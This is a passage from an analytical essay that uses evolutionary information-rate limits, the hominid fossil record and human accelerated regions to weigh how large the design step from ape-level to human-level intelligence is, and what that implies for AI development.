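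Worden illustrates how slow the process might be with a new sense organ that requires 40 bits and raises fitness by 20%. Chance will almost never produce all 40 bits at once, so the organ evolves in ten stages of four bits, each raising fitness by 2%. About one animal in sixteen has the right four bits for the first stage by luck. With a 2% advantage, these animals take about 130 generations to become half the population, and then the next stage can begin. Ten stages take about 1,300 generations, an average of 0.03 bits per generation. Time spent waiting for useful mutations would lower the rate further.

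In the example, however, the stages happen one after another. If each of the ten changes helped without the others, all ten could spread at once in a sexual species, and the 40 bits would take about 130 generations instead of 1,300. With a thousand such changes spreading together, the species would gain about 30 bits per generation. Sex could therefore speed up the gain of information by letting many traits spread at the same time, even though Worden writes that he can think of no way for it to make a new trait spread faster.

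### What recombination changes

The derivation at the start of this section follows a variant from newborns to survivors and assumes that the survivors' offspring inherit it unchanged. This assumption is reasonable for a single gene, but it fails for a combination of genes in sexual species, because *recombination*, the shuffling of the parents' genes, can create the combination in offspring whose parents each had only part of it.

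If each of twenty positions in a genome has a good letter that half the population carries, about one animal in a million has all twenty. If only the half with the most good letters breeds, the breeders average about 11.8 good letters instead of 10, so each good letter's frequency rises to about 59%. If mating then shuffles the letters thoroughly, one newborn in about 41,000 has all twenty. The full set has become 26 times more common, a gain of 4.7 bits in one generation, compared with the one bit the simple limit allows.

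The physicist David MacKay analysed this effect in 1999 and later included it in a textbook. In his model a genome has *G* positions, each good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the less fit half dies. Starting from random genomes, the average individual has *G*/2 good positions, and individuals typically differ from the average by about √*G*/2. Removing the lower half therefore raises the average by an amount proportional to √*G*:

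$$\Delta F \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{G}}{2} \approx 0.4\sqrt{G}$$

Recombination then restores the variation without lowering the average, so the next round of selection works nearly as well. Mutation also creates variation, but mostly by damaging good positions. MacKay found that a population with mutation alone gains at most about one bit per generation, while recombination allows gains of the order of √*G*, or about 10,000 bits for *G* = 10⁸.

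Worden argues that MacKay never defines information properly. MacKay counts good positions, so a random genome already scores half the maximum, and a letter that is good in 60% of genomes carries only about 0.03 bits. The objection is fair for the first few generations but matters little over the whole process. With thorough shuffling, MacKay's population goes from half good to entirely good in about 2√*G* generations. By then selection has fixed *G* binary choices, which is *G* bits on Worden's kind of measure, or an average of √*G*/2 bits per generation.

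MacKay instead attributed the disagreement to how the two models treat fitness. In Worden's model, an animal's genes determine its absolute chance of having offspring, whereas in MacKay's they determine how well it does against its competitors. Worden calls this difference a red herring, but it matters in the example of a thousand simultaneous improvements. If the advantages were absolute, a thousand of 2% each would multiply an animal's offspring by about 400 million, which is impossible. If they are relative, an animal with slightly more of them than its competitors only has to do slightly better than they do.

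Worden's main objection is that fitness isn't additive. Changing letters in a gene does not improve a protein in equal steps, because how the protein folds depends on the whole sequence. Many of a cell's chemical reactions form chains, so one missing enzyme can stop a whole chain. He concludes that fitness is at the very least a product of many terms, so if any term is zero, fitness is zero.

Multiplying the effects of genes instead of adding them doesn't by itself undermine MacKay's result. When the fitter half breeds, only the ranking of individuals matters, and a product ranks them exactly as the sum of its terms' logarithms does. Terms that can be zero are a problem, however. If a new organ is useless until 40 separate details are right, selection can't favor individuals with only some of them right, and recombination breaks up the rare complete set about as readily as it creates one.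 MacKay's additive assumption is therefore a reasonable approximation for traits that many genes influence slightly, such as the size of an existing organ, but a poor one for a new mechanism whose parts are useless separately.

His rate is probably too high for humans even where fitness is additive. A rate of 10,000 bits requires 100 million positions that vary at the same time and all affect fitness. Two people differ at only about three million positions, most of which have little or no known effect. Even if all of them affected fitness, √*G* would be less than 1,800, and selection would use up the variation faster than mutation replaced it.

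### A bound that covers both results

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) derives a limit that does not depend on additive fitness. It defines information by how differently a population would have turned out without selection. As in Adami's physical complexity, a letter that selection determines counts as two bits, and one that selection only favours counts as a fraction of a bit. But letters that individuals share only through recent common ancestry add nothing, because individuals would share them without selection too.

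Let *x* be the share of the population with genotype *g*, and let *w* be that genotype's fitness relative to the average. The bound on the information *D* gained per generation is

$$\Delta D \le kN\langle C\rangle, \qquad C=\sum_g x_g w_g \log_2 w_g$$

where *N* is the population size, the angle brackets denote an average over possible populations, and *k* is 1 for asexual species and 2 when selection acts on both parents. If half the offspring survive and the survivors breed equally, their relative fitness is 2 and *C* comes to exactly one bit. The old speed limit thus reappears as *C*, but the population as a whole can gain up to *kN* times as much.

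The factor of *N* comes from chance. In a population of *N* asexual individuals, a new variant that doesn't affect survival has one chance in *N* of eventually taking over by luck. Weak selection can shift these odds over many generations at very little cost. Strong selection is wasteful because much of its effect is to make the variant spread faster, which doesn't change the final result. In the extreme case, only carriers breed, so the variant takes over in one generation and the population gains one bit per unit of cost. Hledík and colleagues explain that Kimura and Worden got stricter limits because they treated evolution as deterministic.

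Hledík and colleagues give an example with modest selection, using a population of 10,000 and a cost of selection of 0.03 bits. The bound is then 600 bits per generation, so up to 6 × 10⁸ bits, a tenth of the capacity of the human genome, could accumulate in a million generations. They think this probably didn't happen, because some selection was probably strong and environmental changes could have reversed earlier gains.

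Nobody has settled which measure of information is best. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) proposes "reproductive information", which describes an organism in a code designed around the relation between designs and reproductive success. The argument for this measure is that even the simplest living organisms have values too high to be plausibly produced by chance alone. This would help to separate adaptation from accident, but the argument alone does not show how fast selection can add information.

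### The human and chimpanzee lines

Scientific American's *Genes Expressed in Brain Evolving at a Medium Pace* puts the split between the human and chimpanzee lines five to eight million years ago. Six million years at 25 years per generation is 240,000 generations. At one bit per generation, selection could have added at most 240,000 bits, or 30 kilobytes, to the human line. The limit would be 25 kilobytes for a split five million years ago and 40 kilobytes for one eight million years ago. The other rates give very different totals.

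| Basis | Bits per generation | Total over 240,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Worden's 40-bit example | 0.03 | 0.9 kilobytes |
| Simple limit, half survive | 1 | 30 kilobytes |
| Simple limit, two of sixteen survive | 3 | 90 kilobytes |
| Hledík and colleagues' example | 600 | 18 megabytes |
| MacKay's rate with *G* = 10⁸ | 10,000 | 300 megabytes |

Thirty kilobytes is about the size of a short text document and roughly one part in 2,600 of the functional genome, which would be a striking result if it held. But MacKay's rate would allow 24 times as much new information as a genome with 10⁸ binary positions can hold (12.5 megabytes), so at that rate the bound doesn't constrain anything. The difference between humans and chimpanzees may still be small, but we can't infer that from the number of generations.

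The 30 kilobytes also covers only the human line. The chimpanzee line had the same six million years, so selection could account for about 60 kilobytes of difference between the living species, or 240,000 letters at two bits each. If their genomes are about 95% alike, according to a summary on LessWrong, they differ at roughly 155 million letters. Under the simple limit, nearly all those differences must have come from chance.

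Worden applies his limit to the brain. Animals have had complex brains for over 500 million years, or about 100 million generations by his estimate. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the brain, its design contains at most 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes). The human brain's rapid growth happened in the last two million years, less than 1% of those 500 million years. He infers that at most a few per cent of our brain's design is new compared with other primates', and that its growth mainly added more of the same circuits.

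The percentage is uncertain. Two million years is 80,000 generations at 25 years each (Worden's figure of 10,000 would make a generation 200 years long), which gives at most 80,000 bits. That is 0.8% of 10 million bits, but 10 million is an upper limit, and the new part could be a larger share if the mammalian brain's design were much smaller. Scientific American reports one finding that fits Worden's view. A team including the biologist Chung-I Wu found that genes active in the human brain had evolved more slowly since the split. But a slow average across many genes would not rule out a few changes with large effects.

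Worden also rejects the proposal by Noam Chomsky and colleagues that a single recent event gave humans the mental operation behind grammar. He assumes that the change needed 24 bits and that about 2¹³ people were breeding at the time, which gives a probability of 2⁻¹¹, or one in 2,048. This is far above the one-in-a-billion threshold he sets for dismissing an account, and by his method of counting, each generation provides another 2¹³ attempts. The calculation does suggest that a single event couldn't have supplied hundreds of bits of new design.

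### The 25-megabyte ceiling

A genome also has to keep the information it gains. Every generation introduces copying errors, and selection has to remove the harmful ones as fast as they appear. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) tried to calculate how much information mammals could maintain this way.

He began with a principle that biologists sometimes call "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills every embryo carrying it disappears immediately. One that kills a carrier only once in 10,000 cases can spread to about 10,000 animals before it causes a death. In equilibrium each harmful mutation therefore costs about one death, whether it is severe or mild, and every letter that matters takes up the same amount of selection. Yudkowsky estimated that mammals have about one bit of selection per generation and one copying error per 10⁸ letters. On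 those figures selection could protect about 10⁸ letters:

$$10^8\ \text{letters}\times 2\ \text{bits}=2\times10^8\ \text{bits}=25\ \text{MB}$$

Yudkowsky then wrote a short program to check the result. Each pair of simulated parents had four children, and the fitter half of the population bred. With a mutation rate of one in ten, his argument predicted that selection would maintain ten bits, but in the simulation it maintained about twenty. A reader, Wei Dai, rewrote the program and reported that the amount of information selection could maintain rose with the inverse square of the mutation rate. By that rule, the limit for mammals would be around 10¹⁶ letters, millions of times the length of the human genome. Yudkowsky added a warning to the post and asked readers not to cite the calculation.

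The mistake was to infer from "one mutation, one death" that each death removes only one mutation. Wei Dai gave the example of two parents who each have 100 good genes and 100 bad ones. Of their four children, two have 110 good genes and two have 90. If the two with 90 die, the survivors each have ten fewer bad genes than each parent had. Animals with many harmful mutations are more likely to die, and each death removes all the harmful mutations that animal carried.

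The LessWrong summary explains the square. If a genome has *L* positions that matter and each mutates with probability *u*, a newborn has *uL* new errors. Selection among shuffled genomes can remove a number of errors proportional to their spread, which is at most about √*L*. Setting the two equal gives

$$uL \approx \sqrt{L} \quad\Rightarrow\quad L \approx \frac{1}{u^2}$$

This assumes random mating and the perfect elimination of the less fit half, which no wild population achieves. Yudkowsky maintained that only his own calculation had failed, and that species don't visibly gain thousands of bits per generation. The second claim may well be true, but it describes how evolution went and can't replace the mathematical ceiling. The estimate that a tenth of the human genome is functional also counts against the ceiling, since a tenth is about 310 million letters and his argument allowed only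 100 million. Some of those letters could change harmlessly, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

Watkins (2008), in *Selective Breeding analysed as a Communication Channel*, gave a more careful account of how much information a genome can hold. He imagines an imprisoned geneticist, Alice, who can send messages only by breeding fruit flies. She chooses which flies breed in each generation, then releases them. Her colleague Bob catches one fly, reads its genome and decodes the message. Any information Bob receives must have come from Alice's choices, so the longest message she can reliably send measures how much information selection can put into a genome. Bob may catch only one fly because each individual must carry the information for building a fly.

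In Watkins's model, Alice has a target genome and breeds the half of her flies that best match it. If the genomes are short enough for more than half the offspring to escape mutation, she can keep every breeding fly identical to the target, and the message can be up to ln 2/*u* bits long. With an error rate *u* of 10⁻⁸, that is 69 million positions, which is close to Yudkowsky's 100 million. Yudkowsky's reasoning therefore roughly describes a population in which selection keeps perfect copies. Without recombination, a longer genome hardly helps, because the capacity is still only of order log *N*/*u*.

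With recombination and very long genomes, the capacity rises to

$$I \approx \frac{0.11}{u^2}\ \text{bits}$$

Selection barely affects any single position in such a genome, and Alice's message consists of slight biases at a huge number of positions. Watkins compares this to an error-correcting code, which spreads a message over so many symbols that it can be recovered even when individual symbols are corrupted. His formula applies to a population larger than about 1/(4*u*) and assumes that a child can draw each letter from a different parent. In simulations with two parents per child and 500 individuals, sexual breeding still had a large advantage over asexual breeding at low mutation rates.

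Hledík and colleagues simulated this diffuse kind of storage in 40 individuals, each with 1,000 freely shuffled positions where a good letter gave a 1% advantage. Selection kept the good letter at each position in roughly two-thirds of genomes instead of half, which amounts to 0.088 bits per position and 88 bits altogether. The fitness cost was about a thousandth of a bit per generation. They found that for species with realistic population sizes, the theoretical capacity is usually much greater than the size of the genome. Genes that are close together on a chromosome or depend on one another would reduce this capacity, but nobody has a general formula for how much.

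### From generations to programs

The argument about software is that if selection could add only 30 kilobytes in six million years, and those 30 kilobytes turned an ape into a human, then a program at the level of an ape might need only a modest addition to reach human level. This reasoning is valid if the simple limit holds, but the limit fails for the traits that recombination handles best. The limit is more plausible for new mechanisms whose parts must all fit together, and nobody knows how much of the difference between apes and humans consists of such mechanisms. The 30-kilobyte figure therefore gives Premise 1 some support but does not prove it.

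The biological rate is a much weaker guide to how fast a program could gain information. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post claimed that the one-bit limit applies to any self-reproducing organism, "even one based on RNA or silicon". That is roughly right for digital organisms that copy themselves without recombination and learn about their surroundings only through survival. But a program that rewrites itself needn't work this way. When it crashes, it can produce an error message that identifies the faulty line, whereas an animal's death doesn't add a record of which genetic letter was to blame to its relatives' genomes. A program that learns from data can also adjust millions of its numbers after a single example, without making copies of itself and discarding half.

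Tyler, in *No Speed Limit For Evolution*, complains that Worden and MacKay leave out genetic engineering and culture, a second channel by which information passes between generations. He also criticises Worden for leaving out the trial and error that organisms do during their own lives. He thinks the real limit is the number and kind of experiments that can run at the same time. Hledík and colleagues make a related point about genetic algorithms, for which their bound rises in proportion to the number of candidates that have to be tested. Selecting too harshly brings quick improvement but reduces later progress, because it removes variation that the population could have used.

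The number of tests is only part of the rate, since tests differ in how much they reveal. If a fraction *q* of candidate edits pass a test, one pass-or-fail result supplies on average at most

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q-(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\ \text{bits}$$

A pass/fail test gives one bit of information per candidate only when half the candidates pass. If a program tries a million edits a day and one in a thousand passes, it can gain at most about 11,400 bits a day and would need at least three weeks to gain 240,000 bits. If improvements become rarer as the program grows and only one edit in a million passes, the limit falls to about 21 bits a day, and 240,000 bits would take over 30 years. More detailed test results raise these limits. A test with a thousand cases can return up to a thousand bits per candidate, although most of those bits will usually repeat what earlier candidates showed.

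The information also has to be relevant to human-level ability. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) shows that the variation in fitness within a population is equivalent to the information the population gains about its environment through selection. If every version of a program gets the same score, the scores provide no information about which version to keep, however many there are. If the scores differ only in speed, selection can make the program faster but provides no information about how to hold a conversation.

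Software escapes the copying errors behind the 25-megabyte ceiling, since a program can copy a billion bits without a mistake. Commenting on Yudkowsky's post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson noted that von Neumann had shown how computers can correct errors faster than they occur. If evolution never found an equivalent method, he suggested, computers might have an easier time surpassing evolution than people expect. But a program can still damage itself by editing, since a change that improves one function may break another. Detecting the damage requires further tests, which take up part of the testing capacity, much as removing harmful mutations takes up part of natural selection.

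The speed limits also leave out most of the search effort, because they don't count failed variants. With a breeding population of about 10,000, the human line went through at least 2.4 billion lives in 240,000 generations, and each life tested a complete body and brain in real surroundings for years. A program can run a trial in seconds, but a trial that short would miss most of what those lives tested.

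## The record of life: how large the step from animals to humans was

Simple animals evolved into humans only once in the record of life, and nearly all of that evolution happened before the human line began. The dates in the table are rounded. The earliest is the least certain because the first nervous systems left few fossils, so palaeontologists estimate their age from tracks on ancient sea floors and genetic comparisons of living animals.

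| Event | Years ago | Share of the time since the first nervous systems |
|---|---|---|
| First nervous systems | ~600 million | 100% |
| First vertebrates | ~520 million | 87% |
| First primates | ~65 million | 11% |
| Split between the human and chimpanzee lines | ~6 million | 1% |
| Cumulative culture | ~600,000 (disputed) | 0.1% |

*Cumulative culture* means that each generation adds to the techniques it learned from the last, until people have techniques that nobody could have invented alone. Estimates of when it began depend on what counts as evidence. The oldest known stone tools are about 3.3 million years old, but an ape might work out how to make the simplest ones for itself. In 2024 the archaeologists Jonathan Paige and Charles Perreault counted the steps needed to make tools of different ages, and found that the number rose sharply only about 600,000 years ago.

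The last stretch therefore looks very short on a calendar. It also looks short if we count doublings of neurons. Getting from the nematode's 302 neurons to a chimpanzee's 28 billion takes more than 26 doublings, and getting from there to a human's 86 billion takes only 1.6. But two-thirds of a human's neurons are in that last 1.6 doublings, so by plain addition it is the longest stretch of all. (Worms and chimpanzees are stand-ins here, since both have gone on evolving for as long as we have.)

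### Whether brains became harder to improve

If each improvement to a brain made the next one much harder to find, progress should have slowed as brains got better. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, argues that it didn't. *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain little bigger than a chimpanzee's, appeared about 4.2 million years ago, *Homo erectus* about 1.9 million years ago and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago. The second interval is shorter than the first, but steeply diminishing returns would have made it many times longer. Yudkowsky concedes that anyone could pick three fossils with different intervals. He also relies on throat shapes, tools, campfires and brain sizes, which seem to him to have improved at a steady or slightly rising pace, though he admits this is hard to quantify.

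Yudkowsky's argument from energy is better. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation allowed it to do the same work on 19% instead of 20%. If extra thinking had been worth little by then, the brain should have shrunk and the body should have used the saved energy elsewhere. Instead, hominid brains grew to four times the size of a chimpanzee's by his figure (the neuron counts above give three). So better brain designs must have made additional brain tissue more valuable, much as efficient lamps can lead people to buy more lighting. The growth also counts against any theory in which every gain in intelligence requires exponentially more hardware, since humans didn't need brains a hundred times larger. The argument doesn't give a rate of return, however.

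Yudkowsky also thinks that if returns had diminished, other species would have had time to catch up with the leader, as they have with poisons, where millions of species compete and none is far ahead. This is less convincing, because humans did have close competitors. Neanderthals lived until about 40,000 years ago and disappeared as our own species spread. Our species may be the only one left because of how it treated its competitors.

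A more serious difficulty is that selection may not have been steady. Once hominids began to compete with their brains, the share of selection acting on brains could have grown, perhaps a thousandfold. Six million years might then have included as much selection on brains as the previous several hundred million. Yudkowsky accepts that selection on brains almost certainly increased, so he claims only that the returns did not diminish much, not that a small amount of selection brought huge returns.

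He supports it with two standard formulas from population genetics. For a mutation that raises fitness by a fraction *s* in a population of *N*,

$$P(\text{spreads to everyone}) \approx 2s, \qquad \text{generations needed} \approx \frac{2\ln N}{s}$$

In a population of 500,000, a mutation with a 3% advantage has a 6% chance of spreading and needs about 875 generations to do so. With a 0.1% advantage, the chance falls to one in 500 and the time rises to about 26,000 generations. Brains would therefore have practically stopped evolving if the benefit of each improvement had dwindled to almost nothing, but they kept evolving.

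The formulas also imply a limit on how much new machinery could have accumulated. If a mutation helps only when an earlier one is already common, selection can't spread it until the earlier one has spread. In the 240,000 generations since the split, there was time for about 270 such steps in a row if each gave a 3% advantage, or nine if each gave 0.1%. Yudkowsky thinks this is why human brains, even if selection on them was intense, look so much like enlarged chimpanzee brains, with a bigger prefrontal cortex and presumably many small adjustments.

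The argument leaves out failed mutations. A mutation that spread must have been useful, but we can't tell from this how many useless ones came before it. Usefulness here means more surviving offspring, which is not the same as thinking better. Yudkowsky's own example is sexual selection. If everyone wants the cleverest mate, a tiny difference in cleverness can make a large difference to the number of children.

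Yudkowsky then imagines software following the same curve, improved by its own intelligence instead of natural selection. He expects a weak program to get stuck, but he expects one that can make useful changes to itself to get better at making them and so improve faster. The hominid record suggests that the rate of improvement need not fall sharply near human level, but it contains no example of this feedback, because no hominid redesigned its own brain.

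### Whether the hard part comes first

Yudkowsky expects the last stretch to human-level AI to be short for engineers too. He would be astonished if they needed eighty years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, since natural selection took far longer to reach the first than to get from there to the second. Humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture, so he thinks of human intelligence as icing on a cake. He also expects engineers to find most things easier than natural selection did. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because half a wheel is useless, but an engineer can imagine the whole wheel before building it.

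He allows for an exception if engineers matched *Homo erectus* by shortcuts, because they might then have little to build on. Chess programs, for example, beat people without working anything like people, and their skill doesn't carry over to other tasks.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks had drawn a similar conclusion from the timing of evolution in a 1991 paper, *Intelligence without Representation*. Evolution took billions of years to produce creatures that can move about, sense their surroundings and stay alive, and a tiny fraction of that time to add language and expert knowledge. Brooks inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once those basic abilities exist. He therefore built robots with roughly the abilities of insects. The robots reacted directly to what they sensed and had no internal model of the world.

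The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied the same year in *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?* He agreed that a surprising amount of intelligent behaviour needs no thought if a creature's senses respond to the right features of its surroundings. But he argued that what a creature can do without concepts is limited. An insect can react to food in front of it, but a person can also think about bread that is in another room or that ran out yesterday. Kirsh held that some kinds of perception, learning and control require concepts, and that concepts make others much easier to compute. He therefore thought that adding more insect-like reflexes would not eventually produce human thought.

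Brooks answered in *From Earwigs to Humans* (1997), acknowledging that robots built his way had mostly reproduced the movement and navigation of insects. To go further, he proposed a humanoid robot, Cog, which was supposed to develop by using its body and interacting with people. Cog never came close to human thought, so Kirsh's doubt about that route still stands. But Kirsh's argument is about what has to be added to an insect, and it doesn't show that the addition is large. Language models have since complicated the picture, because they can discuss philosophy without anything like an insect's ability to get around a room. Software, at least, evidently doesn't have to gain abilities in the order that evolution produced them.

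### A ceiling and a threshold

Hall draws two opposed arguments from animals. The first is that animals can learn only up to a point. Cats teach their kittens to hunt and chimpanzees acquire many skills, but no chimpanzee will ever build even a chimpanzee-level AI. Humans may have a similar limit at a higher level. Children learn language at a set stage of development, adults settle into a fairly fixed understanding of the world, and nobody's intelligence grows through runaway self-improvement. Since every known mind seems to have a limit, Hall says, anyone who believes in a mind without one has to explain how it would work.

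The opposite argument starts with how differently humans and chimpanzees have fared. There are roughly 100,000 chimpanzees, about as many as the humans born every eight hours. Humans live all over the world because of clothing, shelter and other inventions. Given such similar genes and such different results, Hall finds it hard to avoid concluding that our ancestors crossed some mental threshold. He also compares us with Neanderthals, who were closer relatives. Their brains were about 10% bigger than ours and they survived an ice age in Europe, but by his account their technology hardly changed in 100,000 years. *Homo sapiens* arrived about 46,000 years ago, and the Neanderthals were gone within 6,000 years. Hall thinks a general, unlimited ability to learn would explain the difference.

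He warns that his information about Neanderthals was already out of date in 2007, and this part of the case has since become weaker. Geneticists have found Neanderthal DNA in living people, so Neanderthals interbred with our ancestors. Neanderthals also lived in small, scattered groups, where inventions are easily lost, which could explain their slow innovation even if their individual minds were no different from ours.

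The two arguments don't strictly contradict each other, since animals could have a ceiling that humans broke through. The ceiling is the bigger problem for self-improving software. Natural selection raised it over many lifetimes, not the animals themselves, so a program that really learned like an animal would need something other than itself to search for its improvements.

### How culture could account for the jump

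A large difference in results does not require a large difference in brains. Imagine that each generation invents ten techniques and passes on a fraction *r* of everything it knows. The number of techniques in use eventually settles at

$$S = \frac{10}{1-r}$$

If children learn half of what their parents know, the population ends up with 20 techniques. At 90% it has 100, and at 99% it has 1,000, even though the inventors are equally clever in every case. If nothing is lost, the number grows forever.

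Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, bases his reply to evolutionary arguments about AI on this kind of difference. Almost everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and it passes on only its genes. Humans also pass part of what they learn to the next generation. Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a generation of twenty years. He calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives in the culture, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

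On Pope's account, individual brains improved smoothly, and the sudden change came when what individuals learned began to outlast them. Until then, billions of times more effort had gone into lifetime learning than into changing genes, and the results were lost when each animal died. Pope thinks AI development has no comparable bottleneck to remove, because developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model and keep what it learns. He doesn't rule out a rapid takeoff. He thinks AIs might cause one by doing AI research or by seeking out new training data, but he regards these as different mechanisms from the one behind the human leap, and thinks we should judge them by evidence from AI itself.

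His factor of 100,000 is only an illustration, because it treats one update to a brain as equal to one generation's change in the genes, and nobody has measured the two in the same units. The mechanism doesn't depend on that number, and it also fits an experiment that Esther Herrmann, Michael Tomasello and colleagues published in 2007. They gave the same tests to 105 children aged about two and a half and 106 chimpanzees. The two groups did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children were much better at learning from others.

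In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) sees a lot of truth in the idea that humans are individually cleverer, but attributes our advantage mainly to symbolic language and cumulative technology. He calls this a "zero-to-one difference", which nobody can repeat by moving up another step.

Yudkowsky had considered the same objection. He argues that even if some device could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years, so culture needs brains that can use it. He adds that humans may have barely crossed the threshold for accumulating knowledge. They have to explain things to each other slowly in words, while AIs could copy complete skills. He acknowledges, however, that going from keeping none of what is learned to keeping 1% might matter far more than going from 1% to 99%. A thousand creatures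 that keep a little of what they learn could then outperform a hundred million that keep nothing, and perfect copying would add less than one might expect. He replies that the printing press only made an existing ability more efficient, yet seems to have brought larger gains than writing or speech did.

Much of this dispute is about whether AI could surpass humans by as much as humans surpassed chimpanzees, which is a different question from whether it could reach human level. Even if no comparable step beyond humans is possible, software could still make the step from animal to human level. If that step came largely from culture, it may even be easier for software, since the culture already exists in a form that a program can read. But a program that reached human level by reading would get much of its ability from the search that humans had already done.

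We also can't simply divide the credit between brains and culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes a feedback loop in which useful know-how gave an advantage to people who were good at learning it, so selection favoured bigger brains and better social learning, which allowed more know-how. If he is right, the six million years since the split included a great deal of selection for the ability to learn from others. That ability may depend on quite a small part of the genome and still be hard to find.

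### What natural selection was aiming at

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a different reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that chimpanzees were never selected for making technology or doing science and that their lives reward other skills, so it isn't surprising if fairly simple changes would make them much better at both. If natural selection had instead favored engineering ability for hundreds of millions of years, and had produced a good engineer only after tripling the size of an ape's brain, we might conclude that a small change can have an enormous effect on intelligence.

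Christiano thinks humans are better than chimpanzees at what chimpanzees evolved to do, but the gap there is far less dramatic. He adds that natural selection doesn't favor traits for their distant benefits. An individual gains little from passing on knowledge that will help other people's grandchildren, even if the species eventually takes over the planet because of it. As the environment changed, selection may quite suddenly have begun to favor skills that had been nearly irrelevant.

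AI developers, by contrast, try to make useful systems from the start. Many of them are looking for easy changes that would make a program much better at science, and they would notice if they found one. Christiano therefore expects developers to make the easy improvements as they become available, which would make progress more continuous.

Christiano's argument is a good reason not to assume that AI will repeat the hominid jump. It is weaker as an objection to premise 1, and in one way it supports the premise, because if simple changes to an ape's brain are enough for technology, the remaining distance in design is small. Christiano only denies that we can infer from this distance how hard it is to improve a system that people have already optimised for the purpose. His argument is also weaker when applied to a program that someone has evolved on a narrow task. A program selected for sorting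 lists could have large unused potential for something else, just as an ape did.

### Whether the brain is an algorithm or a store of content

The economist Robin Hanson objects to treating intelligence as one design that somebody can improve all at once. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about this. Hanson thinks a capable mind depends on a huge accumulation of useful content, most of it from many small innovations. He does not think humans got ahead of other animals through a single leap in architecture. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he reads the scientific literature as showing several modest improvements to the brain.

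He argues that those improvements took humans so far from chimpanzees because useful genes can't normally pass from one species to another. When early humans acquired an advantage, chimpanzees couldn't copy it. Human inventions, however, spread through imitation and trade, which limits how far one group can get ahead. If he is right, the hominid record is a poor guide to what happens among companies or programs that can copy each other.

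Hanson also distinguishes between measuring a part of a system by the resources it uses and by the lines of code needed to specify it. The cortex is large and rather uniform, so it may use most of the brain's resources but need little code. In *sciam blog article* (Smigrodzki, 2016), a message to a mailing list, Hanson grants that large parts of the brain may be simple. But he says that other parts may be complicated even if they are small, and that adequate substitutes for them could take a long time to build.

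Smigrodzki replies that the complicated parts of the brain are not the ones that matter for intelligence. He spent several years unsuccessfully looking for genes that wire up one part of the brain, and he agrees that the brainstem will take a long time to understand. But he thinks the brainstem mainly handles things like messages to and from the gut, while intelligence resides in the cortex and a few connected structures that need little genetic code. He puts the change from chimpanzee to human at well under 9 megabytes and guesses it might be as small as 9 kilobytes. He adds that altering a mouse and observing the results takes between six months and a couple of years, while a programmer can change some code and see the first results in five minutes.

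Nine kilobytes over 240,000 generations is 0.3 bits per generation, very close to Kimura's rate. But Smigrodzki offers the nine kilobytes as a guess, and they cover only the difference between human and chimpanzee brains, which have nearly everything else in common. A programmer who doesn't start with the equivalent of a chimpanzee brain also has to supply what the two share. That includes much of what Hanson means by content, such as the drives that make an infant pay attention to faces and voices. The five-minute experiments, though a real advantage, would miss most of what a lifetime tests.

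### Small changes in DNA and what they do to neurons

Geneticists can look for the changes directly. Human accelerated regions (HARs) are stretches of DNA that hardly changed in other animals for a very long time, then changed quickly in the human line. Their long stability suggests that they do something important, and the burst of change suggests that selection may have favoured something new. The first discovered, HAR1, is active in the developing cortex. *Synthesis, purification and crystallization of a putative critical bulge of HAR1 RNA* reports 18 human changes in this region, compared with 0.27 expected by chance, and only two differences between chimpanzees and chickens.

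Researchers have identified about 3,000 of these regions, averaging about 260 letters, according to *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development* (2025). About 96% of them don't code for proteins. Many are *enhancers*, which raise the activity of particular genes. We know little about what most of them do. Experimenters who put the human version of one enhancer, HARE5, into mice found evidence that it enlarged the cortex. The human version of another enhancer changed a gene's activity in a way that suggests a role in limbs.

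*Human Chromosomes Evolved at Hyperspeed to Give Us Better Brains*, a press release by Gadye from the University of California, San Francisco, describes a 2025 study by Yin Shen's team. The researchers grew neurons from human and chimpanzee cells. The human neurons grew several *neurites*, the thin extensions that carry signals to and from other cells, while the chimpanzee neurons usually grew only one. When the team engineered human HARs into chimpanzee neurons, those neurons also grew many more neurites. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of the two species, because the researchers changed the DNA and observed the effect.

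HARs can account for at most 2.5% of the 1% of DNA that differs between the species, so the press release's further claim that they make up "a big portion" of it is wrong. Three thousand regions of 260 letters contain 780,000 letters, while 1% of the genome is about 31 million. The correct figure supports premise 1 better, because it means that a very small amount of DNA may have affected how neurons grow. If each region had as many changes as HAR1 (most have fewer), there would be 54,000 changed letters, or 13.5 kilobytes at two bits each.

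Growing more neurites in a dish is not the same as being more intelligent, and other experiments complicate the comparison. *Comparison of induced neurons reveals slower structural and functional maturation in humans* (Schörnig, Ju and colleagues, 2021) found that chimpanzee and bonobo neurons had a greater total length of neurites than human ones during the first two weeks, and were more active. In *Species-specific maturation profiles of human, chimpanzee and bonobo neural cells* (2019), human neurons also developed more slowly but overtook the others after four to five weeks, with longer branches and higher firing rates. These results don't contradict the UCSF study, because total length and number of neurites are different measures, but they do show that which species' neurons look more advanced depends on when they are measured. None of the experiments can show how many such changes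 a chimpanzee would need before it could learn a language.

### The attempt to plot intelligence against information

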